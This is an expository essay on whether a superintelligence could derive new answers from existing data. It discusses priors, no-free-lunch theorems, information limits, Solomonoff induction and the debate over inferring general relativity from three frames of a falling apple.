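# Whether a superintelligence could find new answers in data that already exist

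## The argument, the objections and what it means for an answer to be in the data

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. People who expect such systems to arrive disagree about how quickly one could add to human knowledge, and much of the disagreement is about where new knowledge comes from. Scientists make observations and then reason about them. Faster computers speed up the reasoning, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the person reading the results. If most open questions need new observations, the pace of experiment will limit even a very capable system. Some writers think many open questions don't need them, because the answers are already implicit in stored measurements, images, genomes and papers, and a good enough reasoner could work them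 out.

A current version of this argument appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. The supplement's page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* first concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for results. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would shorten the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison is too pessimistic, because thinking can replace some of the waiting.

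### Trading thought for experiment

They list six ways this can happen. The boldest is that a reasoner can often skip a test by thinking longer and better, because previous observations already contain the answer. Their example is that AI systems can learn to pilot robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This is a fair example, though a robot simulator is itself built from many earlier measurements of mass, friction and motion.

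Four of the remaining ways still use tests but reduce the time or effort they take. A reasoner may think until it finds a faster test that is about as reliable. It may run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. It may run several complicated tests at once, if untangling their mixed results takes less work than running them one at a time. Or it may build equipment that does the experiments faster. For example, instead of ordering many drugs separately from a laboratory, it could order one bacterium that carries the genes to make all of them. The last way is to proceed without the answer, by building a device that will work whichever of the reasoner's ten best guesses is true.

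The supplement offers stronger evidence that testing can be made faster and less expensive than that it can be skipped. Planners expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. This shows that capable people can reduce a bottleneck, but not that thought can replace observation, since somebody still had to read the DNA. For the bolder claim that testing can be skipped, the supplement relies mainly on Einstein as an example of someone who deduced a great deal from few observations. It concludes that the need for experimental data may well constrain an AI, but probably less than people would intuitively expect.

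### Four things "in the data" can mean

Much of the dispute comes from the phrase "the answer is in the data", which can describe four situations. A drawer holding a year of a family's supermarket receipts can illustrate them.

A *stated answer* is already written down somewhere, so it can be found by searching. The price of a jar of coffee on 3 March is a stated answer because it is printed on one of the receipts.

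An *entailed answer* follows by logic from what is given, whether or not anyone has worked it out. For example, no single receipt shows the total spent on coffee, but the prices printed on all the receipts allow only one sum.

A *supported answer* is one that the data make more probable than its rivals but do not prove. If in May the family began to buy nappies every week, there is probably a baby in the house, though they might be shopping for a neighbour.

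An *unsettled answer* is one that the data do not favour over its rivals, however anyone analyses them. The colour of the baby's eyes is unsettled because the receipts would look the same for brown eyes as for blue, so even a cleverer reader could not work out the colour from them. Philosophers of science call it *underdetermination* when several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well.

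These labels depend on the particular body of data. One photograph in the drawer would move the answer about the baby's eyes from unsettled to stated. The labels also don't indicate how much work it takes to find an answer. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not do, points out that the rules of chess entail the true value of every position on the board, but a table listing those values would be astronomically large.

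Four recurring objections to the argument bear on different parts of this scheme. The first, that a system can return only what it has stored, overlooks answers that follow logically from what is stored. The second is Plato's puzzle about inquiry, which concerns whether anyone could recognise a new answer. The third is that data favour no conclusion without a prior, and the mathematician David Wolpert's work on learning algorithms supports it. The fourth comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who holds that the observations needed to answer the questions people care about most do not exist.

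### Whether a system can return more than it has stored

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the storage objection as a common question, whether AIs can only parrot what humans have said, and do not attribute it to a particular critic. In its plain form, the objection is false even of simple machines. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, because its designers stored a procedure that yields entailed answers without limit. The IBM engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not play chess nearly as well as it did.

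A more careful objection is that language models, unlike calculators, learn by predicting text that people wrote, and so should end up knowing only what those people knew. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* replies with a thought experiment about the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. Suppose developers train an AI to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training strengthens whatever parts of the system lead to better predictions, and the best way to predict where Brahe will put Mars is to work out how Mars moves. The journal records how Mars moved as well as what Brahe believed, so a perfect predictor of the journal would have to know something that Brahe did not.

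This shows that a learner can in principle exceed the people it learns from. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a separate question whether any particular training process will find the law or only a patchwork of habits that predicts nearly as well.

### Recognising an answer nobody knows yet

The puzzle about inquiry goes back some 2,400 years to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates and a young visitor named Meno try without success to define virtue. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates the question as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, and he cannot inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire into. For a superintelligence searching old records, the worry is that it might generate the right answer among a million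 wrong ones and be unable to pick it out.

Socrates replies with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates has him count, and the area comes to sixteen. The boy tries three feet and gets nine. Then he admits that he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, which cuts it in half, and shows that a square built on the diagonal contains four such halves. Each half is two square feet, so the boy counts eight in the new square. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul already had this knowledge before birth, and that all learning is recollection.

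Few later philosophers accepted the part about previous lives, but Gail Fine, a scholar of ancient philosophy, keeps the rest. According to a review of her 2014 book, *The Possibility of Inquiry*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she finds two worries in Meno's speech. The *targeting objection* is that an inquirer with no idea of a thing has nothing to aim at. The *recognition objection* is that such an inquirer would not recognize the thing on finding it. She thinks both are sound for someone whose mind is a complete blank on the subject. But people who lack knowledge are rarely in that state. They have true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, such as the boy's belief that a square has four equal sides, and those are enough to start from and to check against. Her reviewer doubts that this was Plato's whole answer, partly because Meno himself seems to distinguish knowledge from correct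 belief before Socrates mentions the distinction. This doubt is about how to interpret Plato and doesn't affect the reply itself.

Other ancient schools gave similar replies. In Marshall's interview with Fine, *All you wanted to know about Plato on Meno's Paradox*, Fine describes Aristotle as requiring some prior cognition for inquiry, the Stoics and Epicureans as requiring outline concepts that people grasp before they inquire, and the sceptic Sextus Empiricus as requiring no more than the way things appear. She also distinguishes a "matching" requirement, that the inquirer already know the very thing in question, from a "stepping stone" requirement, that the inquirer know something suitably related to it. Only the matching requirement would make discovery impossible, and there is no good reason to accept it.

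The boy's lesson is better evidence about recognizing an answer than about finding one. The boy tried sides of four feet and three feet, then gave up, and Socrates drew the diagonal for him. But by counting squares, the boy could reject both wrong answers and confirm the right one without knowing the solution beforehand. People often have a test for an answer long before they have the answer. For example, they can check whether a key opens a lock without knowing in advance which key will. The puzzle remains where the only available test is fit with the data and several rival answers fit equally well.

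### Why data need a prior

Calculating how far data should change a reasoner's beliefs requires three concepts. A *bit* is the information gained by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities, so singling out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits. A *prior* is the probability a reasoner assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the data. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for combining the prior with the evidence. With two rival hypotheses, the reasoner gets the updated odds by multiplying the prior odds of the first against the second by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

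Suppose an old diary notes whether it rained each day, and the diarist was right 90% of the time, on wet days and dry days alike. An entry that reads "rain" is nine times as likely if it rained (90%) as if it did not (10%). In a place where half of all days are wet, the entry moves the odds of rain from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. In a desert where one day in a hundred is wet, it moves them from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of only about 8%. The results differ because the climates differ, even though the entry and the reader's skill are the same. MacKay (2003) does the same calculation in *Introduction to Information Theory*, the opening chapter of his textbook, for a computer guessing whether a corrupted digit was a 0 or a 1. He notes that nobody can find the probabilities without making some assumption about the prior.

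The desert's figure of one day in a hundred can come from other records, but someone has to interpret those records too, with a prior of their own. A group of results in computer science, the *no-free-lunch theorems*, shows that data can't remove the need for a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with porridge. A bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules that assign a verdict to every kind.

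Suppose someone tastes six of the eight kinds and finds them all unpleasant. Each tasting halves the number of possible rules, so six tastings reduce 256 rules to four. All four fit the tastings and differ only on the two untasted kinds: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever a learner predicts about these two kinds, it will be completely right under one rule, half right under two, and completely wrong under one. If all 256 rules were equally probable at the start, the remaining four are equally probable too, and every method of prediction has an average error of one half on the untasted kinds, the same as tossing a coin. The taster needed eight bits to identify the rule and has six. The tastings don't contain the other two bits, so no amount of thought about them can supply those bits.

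Most people would still bet that the remaining bowls are nasty. They may well be right, but they are relying on a belief that porridge is consistent from bowl to bowl, and that belief did not come from these six bowls.

Wolpert proved the best-known theorems of this kind in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he considers two scientists who reason from data to hypotheses in different ways and concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's. Scientists prefer to test hypotheses on held-back data, and he argues that this preference must correspond to some prior, though one that is hard to write down. He claims that logic alone cannot justify a choice among methods, not that all methods do equally well in practice.

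Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he goes too far. They argue that giving every rule the same probability amounts to assuming that past cases teach nothing about new ones, so the choice isn't neutral and learning unsurprisingly fails. They see no reason to grant the assumption. Without it, a weaker result still holds: no method that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other method would. Every such method has a bias that suits it to only some worlds.

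Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose a bias that they think suits every interesting world. They point out that if all sequences of sky colours are equally probable, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. They would have a learner give more weight to simpler rules, meaning those that a shorter computer program can produce. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some methods beat coin-tossing under this weighting, though the advantage they prove is small and nobody can compute the weights exactly.

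They also acknowledge the limits of simplicity. Suppose the true label of each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, is its first digit. A learner who sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all the other eight. If the learner had seen a random selection of the strings, it would very probably have found the true rule.

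The objection about priors is therefore correct, but it is weaker than it first appears. It applies equally to human scientists, who have made discoveries anyway. Like them, a superintelligence would not start from nothing, because its prior could include everything people have learned about which kinds of explanation tend to work. That prior could also mislead it, and the risk would be greatest where its records cover only the first eight strings.

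### What analysis cannot add

The diary also gives a way to put a number on how much a record contains. Before anyone opens it, and supposing that wet and dry days are equally common, whether it rained on a given day is worth exactly one bit. A perfect diary would supply the whole bit. For a diary that is wrong with probability *f*, MacKay gives the amount as

1 − [*f* log₂(1/*f*) + (1 − *f*) log₂(1/(1 − *f*))].

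With *f* = 0.1 the bracket comes to about 0.47, so the entry carries about 0.53 bits. A record that is right nine times in ten therefore holds only slightly more than half of what there is to know. The figure also depends on the prior. In the desert, where the reader was already nearly sure of dry weather, the formula adapted to those odds gives an average of about 0.025 bits per entry.

No analysis of the entry can raise the figure, because processing a record cannot increase the information it carries about the world. This result is called the *data processing inequality*. In *Lecture 4* of a course on information theory, Xie states it for any chain *X* → *Y* → *Z* in which *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Here *X* is the weather, *Y* is the diary entry and *Z* is whatever an analyst derives from the entry. The theorem is that *I*(*X*;*Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*;*Z*), where *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the information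 that *Y* carries about *X*.

The proof adds up, in two orders, the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X*. The first order starts with *Y* and then adds whatever more *Z* gives. *Z* depends on the weather only through the entry, so it adds nothing, and the total is *I*(*X*;*Y*). The second order starts with *Z*, which gives *I*(*X*;*Z*), and then adds whatever more *Y* gives, which cannot be less than zero. The two totals are equal, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*;*Y*).

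Xie's summary of the theorem, that "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference", does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares. The theorem limits what can be inferred from the data, but it doesn't measure how close anyone has come to that limit. It also ignores the work of calculation, which is why computer scientists have a separate notion of *usable information*, the part that a reasoner with limited computing power can extract. The limit applies to all the records taken together, so combining records can reveal more than any one of them. Rereading one diary adds no information, but comparing three diaries can reduce error if each diarist errs independently 10% of the time. By MacKay's figures for a digit stored three times, taking the majority brings that error down to about 3%.

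Records can also support one another in less obvious ways, and a better reasoner could make more use of these. MacKay describes the Hamming code, which stores four yes/no facts along with three extra entries. Each extra entry records whether the number of yeses among a certain three of the facts is odd or even. If a clerk miscopies any one of the seven entries, at least one of these checks fails, and each possible mistake makes a different combination of them fail. A reader who knows the rule can therefore find and correct the mistake, while a reader who has the same data but doesn't know the rule would not notice it. Engineers built this redundancy in on purpose, but natural records have a similar kind wherever a law connects one measurement with another, and a reasoner who discovers the law can use each measurement to check the rest.

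### Thinkism and the missing observations

Kelly objects that existing data contains too little to answer many questions. In his essay *Thinkism*, first published in 2008, he attacks the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would bring a cascade of inventions within days of its arrival. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific literature, or get from the record of past nuclear experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

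The essay combines two claims. The first is that the necessary data do not exist: people do not have enough of the right observations to come close to solving ageing, and thinking about potential data will not produce them. The second is that collecting the data takes calendar time, because cells metabolise at their own pace and experiments on living things cannot be hurried. Kelly thinks computer simulations have the same limit, since somebody has to check them against the real thing. He accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly.

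A long reply, *Think Twice* (2013), addresses the two claims separately. It disputes the need for new data with examples from history. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials and skills to make hot-air balloons, but no recorded balloon flew until 1783. Lenses existed for over two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to reveal cells. In such cases people already had everything they needed, but nobody had combined it. *Think Twice* also argues that smarter or more specialised reasoners need less information to reach a conclusion. It gives an example from perception, a study in which half of the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of six by seven pixels, which about 168 bits can specify.

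The balloons are a good example of unused knowledge, but the portrait is weaker evidence. Picking out one face from a million takes only about twenty bits, so 168 bits are plenty if the viewer already remembers Napoleon's face. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could tell only that the pixels might show a face. Recognizing him depends on matching sparse data to a rich prior, so the example gives little reason for optimism where the prior is poor, as it is for much of the biology Kelly has in mind.

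*Think Twice* responds to the claim about calendar time by proposing that a superintelligence could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones first. It cites a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. This may all be true, and it answers the complaint that experiments are slow. But *Think Twice* also openly concedes that experiments are necessary, since understanding biology has taken many millions of them.

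So the two sides are closer than they sound. Kelly overstates his case when he writes that physicists would learn nothing new without a collider, because old data can entail or support answers that nobody has worked out. But when the data leave an answer unsettled, his critics have no way to find it without collecting more. Whether existing data is enough varies from one question to the next, and the two sides still disagree about how many of the questions people care about it can answer.

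rfarell sorts hard questions by what stands in the way. Some need only the right idea, and a superintelligence would be very strong at those. Others are limited by data: nobody measured the relevant quantity, the evidence has since been destroyed, or the evidence is so entangled with unobserved causes that many different histories would have left the same traces. It may also be hard to tell beforehand which kind a question is, and often the only way to learn that a problem had no shortcut is to look for one and fail.

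## Inferring the laws of physics from three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the argument far more boldly in 2008, in a short story called *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, and each either brightens or dims by a factor of 256. The sequence of changes forms a string of binary digits. The best minds on Earth try to work out what it encodes by thinking alone, because they can't run experiments on the source or ask it for a different message.

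### What each grid adds

The message shows structure almost at once. The second block of 32 digits differs from the first in only seven places, where two random blocks would differ in about sixteen. A match that close would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. After 16,384 digits, or 512 blocks, the message begins roughly to repeat, as a scanned picture does when the scanner starts a new row. The stars stop signalling after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 digits, which take about a month and a half to arrive.

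After scientists spend ten years on this one grid, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a board of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against fitting a theory to the data after the fact, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the theories the students invent predict the other 224.

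Then a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. Comparing it with the first grid shows how far things have moved. The third grid shows how that movement is changing, and the scientists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth could show how that change is changing, but this turns out not to matter, so the grid adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the scientists expect. Nearly everything the scientists learn comes from the first three grids, although all seven are the same size.

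Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented *general relativity* by the third frame of a falling apple. Newton's theory of gravity holds that masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it in 1915, holds that mass and energy curve space and time, and that falling things follow the curvature. Yudkowsky allows that the superintelligence might still rank Newton's theory higher, but thinks Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says it might guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

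The third frame corresponds to the third grid, because three positions are the fewest that can show acceleration. But the scientists in the story have a large advantage over the webcam system, because they grew up in a physical world and can draw on centuries of mathematics. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection, arguing that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented projections and calculus as pure mathematics. That seems plausible, but the scientists also know from experience that worlds tend to have objects and that the objects obey laws. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that no system could be superintelligent and know nothing, because what people call intelligence is mostly a stock of patterns built up from earlier data. On this view, if the designers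 built in a bias towards the right kind of law, that bias would itself be knowledge and would have had to come from somewhere.

### How much one digit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a mind could learn from a few pictures. Each additional bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability *p* predict that the next bit will be 1, and the others predict 0. A 1 arrives with probability *p* and rules out 1 − *p* of the probability. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and rules out *p*. On average the bit removes 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the probability, which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. If *p* is 99%, a 0 removes 99% of the probability but arrives only one time in a hundred, so the average removed is about 2%.

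Thirty yes-or-no observations can at best pick out one hypothesis in about a billion. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the possibilities each time needs about 72 observations to do the same. Better reasoning can therefore more than halve the data needed in this example, but no reasoner can succeed with fewer than thirty observations except by luck.

Yudkowsky concedes two more limits. A repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed copy would, and a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated in every world the reasoner thinks possible. He objects that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be close to what scientists already achieve. He points out that the energy of a supernova is also limited, but a flameproof suit would not protect anyone from one.

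### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures the scientists in his story against an ideal method, *Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and, like Lattimore and Hutter's learner, favours the shorter ones. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the standard formula. For a string of observations *x*,

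*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and the length is in bits. A program of 20 bits therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a program of 30 bits. To predict the next digit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that would print a 1 with the total for those that would print a 0. When the digit arrives, every program that got it wrong drops out.

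The method cannot make many mistakes on any pattern that a short program generates. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long. It starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and keeps it, because it is never wrong. Each time the method guesses wrong, programs with at least half of the surviving weight predicted the wrong digit and are eliminated. The weights sum to at most 1 at the start, so the method can make at most 1,000 mistakes before only the true program's weight is left, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser limit, about 1.4 times the length of the program, from a result that also covers random sequences. Solomonoff proved a similar result for partly random data in 1978. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared difference between his method's probabilities and the true ones cannot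 exceed the complexity of the true distribution, which is roughly the length of the shortest program for it.

This guarantee is strong, but it helps little with three frames of video, because all the mistakes may come at the beginning of the data, where those frames are. It also covers only the prediction of digits, so two programs that predict the same digits both remain candidates, even if one contains Newton's law and the other Einstein's.

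Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. The usual reason given is that it has to add up infinitely many programs, although people can approximate many infinite sums well enough. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a deeper reason, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. No computer program that predicts digits can eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence by calculating, at each step, the probability the predictor gives each digit and writing down one with a probability of no more than 50%. The predictor never learns this sequence. A superintelligence that runs on a computer would also be unable to learn some patterns, although those patterns need not matter.

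Researchers can still build approximations. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a proof that efficient prediction of this kind would be possible if computers could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Nobody knows how to make that estimate efficiently in general.

The weights also depend on the programming language. A translator exists between any two general-purpose languages, so program lengths in the two differ by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters over a long run of data, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, a suitable choice of language can make it arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard this as a nuisance that arises only with artificial languages rigged to favour a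 particular string, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one. They also note that the influence of priors eventually disappears but can be significant in the short term.

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually answer that different programming languages lead to the same predictions given enough data, and that computable approximations make the method usable. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a tension between these answers, because the approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Three frames are very little data, so the choice of language could decide the result for the apple.

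### What three frames contain

Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and somebody drops the apple at the moment of the first. The apple has fallen about 0.5 cm by the second frame and about 2.2 cm by the third, so it fell 0.5 cm in the first interval and 1.6 cm in the second. The difference between these, about 1.1 cm, is called the *second difference*, and it is the only information three frames contain about the acceleration. It would be the same if the apple had already been falling when the filming began. It equals the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time between frames, which here is 9.8 m/s² × (1/30 s)², or 1.1 cm.

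The camera records positions in pixels, not centimetres. If its picture has 480 rows of pixels and shows a scene one metre high, the second difference is about five pixels. Locating the apple to a tenth of a pixel in each frame would give the second difference to within about 5%. That is roughly enough to distinguish twenty values, or a little over four bits of information. Converting the result into metres per second squared requires the apple's actual size and the time between frames, which the pictures don't provide.

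Three positions can't even confirm that the acceleration is constant, because some choice of starting point, starting speed and constant acceleration will fit any three positions. Testing whether it is constant takes at least four frames.

General relativity changes the prediction for a falling apple only slightly. Near the Earth's surface the correction is roughly *GM*/*rc*², where *G* is the constant that sets the strength of gravity, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little less than a billionth. Applied to 1.1 cm, it is about eight trillionths of a metre, less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. The webcam's pixels are more than a hundred million times too coarse to show it.

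Even a perfect camera wouldn't help the system choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Neither theory specifies the Earth's mass, so it has to be chosen to fit the observed fall. Someone who believes Newton can account for the relativistic correction by assuming a mass a billionth larger or smaller. With only one number to explain, both theories fit it exactly. The three frames are therefore equally probable under both, and seeing them would leave the system's odds between the theories unchanged.

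### Rival explanations and missing controls

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 post by titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a PhD in computational physics. titotal grants that the system would be excellent at mathematics and could somehow work out how the image file encodes a picture, a puzzle that people have set one another with real files. titotal also grants that one image would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turned slightly between two images, the system could notice that points near the middle of the red patch had moved more than points near its edge, and that some markings had vanished on one side and others had appeared on the other. It could reasonably guess that the patch was a solid object turning in three dimensions. A third frame would let it think about acceleration.

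titotal argues that returns diminish quickly once the system has inferred constant acceleration, so frame 21 adds very little to the first 20. The later grids hardly matter in Yudkowsky's story either, but he and titotal disagree about how much the system knows by the time the returns run out. titotal also points out that, in a dark room with the lens caps on, a 400-megapixel camera produces far more raw data than the crude camera made for the Game Boy, a 1990s handheld games console, but no more knowledge.

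The remaining observation, an apple accelerating downwards, has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Some invisible property like electric charge might draw things to the ground, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object roughly 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. A system that prefers simple explanations would have little reason to suppose such an object exists.

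The video also can't show how gravity changes with distance. Under an inverse-square law, an apple's acceleration increases by about three parts in ten million as it falls one metre closer to the Earth's centre. Under an inverse-cube law, the increase would be about five parts in ten million. No webcam could distinguish these from each other or from constant acceleration.

If the system did suspect that masses attract each other, it might look at two apples falling side by side. They would fall without visibly moving closer, which seems to be evidence against the idea. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and so an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In empty space, with nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre in the first ten seconds, and they would take about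 thirty hours to meet. titotal's figures are smaller (an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹², a tenth of a billionth of a metre in ten seconds and five days to meet), apparently because the post uses the force in newtons as the acceleration without dividing by the mass.

The correction doesn't change the argument. titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over an enormous number of videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples side by side could change the airflow in a way that consistently pushes them together. To measure the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a rod hanging from a wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that a reasoner has to isolate a cause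 before measuring it, and that arrangements like Cavendish's don't occur by accident.

The blade of grass has the same problem. How far it bends depends on gravity, but also on its density and stiffness, and its stiffness depends on the water pressure in its cells. A single picture of a bent blade could equally show limp grass in weak gravity or stiff grass in strong gravity.

titotal has one more objection. The post begins with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Later titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, and that the software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody could correctly deduce from these pictures that the objects in them obey general relativity, because they don't. A system with only a few images would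 also have to consider that its whole world might be a simulation, and a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would have no reason to include general relativity.

The trick shows that images like these don't entail general relativity, but the images could still support it, since evidence can favour a conclusion that turns out to be false. Yudkowsky didn't say that the images would prove anything.

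### Considering a theory and believing it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that, after three frames, Newton's law of attraction would be near the top of the system's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This goes further than Yudkowsky's words, which say only that the system would have Einstein's theory under consideration. titotal considers the weaker reading, and rejects it on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations without having deduced them.

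The weaker reading is too easy to satisfy in one respect, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, before the first frame arrives. The claim is interesting only if general relativity has enough weight to be worth attention. Since the frames don't change the odds between general relativity and Newton's theory, that weight depends on how much longer one theory is than the other. If general relativity took ten more bits to write down, it would have about a thousandth of the weight of Newton's theory, and a fast reasoner could easily keep it in mind. If it took a thousand more bits, it would have about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the weight, and no reasoner would have cause to single it out.

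Some readers who answered titotal thought the difference in length might be small, or might even favour Einstein. Einstein's central equation is short for someone who already has the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier. Newton's theory may look shorter partly because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols that describe it. titotal objected that Newton's theory needs far fewer symbols and is much easier to program. The readers replied that a simulation that runs quickly need not have the shortest description, and that Solomonoff's weights count only length.

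titotal then conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. But the webcam system has three pictures and none of that. This seems right, and there is a further difficulty for both theories. "Things accelerate downwards at this rate" is much shorter than either of them and fits the apple equally well.

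Hutter's estimate of the length of the laws of physics shows that they are short, but it doesn't show that three frames contain the right bits to find them. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimates that a program containing the standard model of particle physics and gravity, which together cover almost all known physics, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He suspects the shortest version might be only a tenth of that. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, come to about 22 million bits, well over a hundred times the 160,000 in Hutter's estimate. This comparison makes Yudkowsky's claim look reasonable, and one of titotal's critics argued similarly that a few megabytes of images would be more than enough. But the frames are nearly identical, so most of their bits are repetition.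 Most of the rest describe the apple's skin, the background and the electrical noise in the camera, which have little or nothing to do with gravity. Yudkowsky's own two further limits exclude both kinds of bits.

The readers were right that considering a theory is useful even without believing it. A system considering both theories could work out which observations would distinguish them, such as the orbit of Mercury or the bending of starlight near the Sun, but it would still have to find or make those observations.

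### What else a real video holds

Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that a real video shows much more than an apple. Shadows reveal a light source, and the sharpness of their edges indicates how wide it looks. Drops of water on the skin bend light. The blue, green and red parts of the picture differ slightly at the edges of objects, because the lens bends each colour by a different amount. Grass and apples depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics, so a system that could simulate many possible worlds might search for laws that would produce apples.

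Some of this is good evidence, but much of it is about light and matter, so it bears on gravity only indirectly. A webcam also loses most of it, because each pixel records only how much light came through red, green and blue filters. Many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers, so nobody can recover the full spectrum from them. titotal agreed that a system with a spectrograph, an instrument that measures each wavelength separately, could get further, perhaps as far as guessing that light comes in discrete packets. But using a spectrograph would mean making a new kind of observation.

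One reader suggested that astronomy better shows what intelligence can do with little data. Astronomers detect unseen planets from the regular dimming of their stars, and work out what stars are made of from their light. titotal answered that they can do so because physicists had already established the relevant laws through long experimentation on Earth. That prior knowledge lets astronomers learn a lot from faint signals, and the webcam system doesn't have it.

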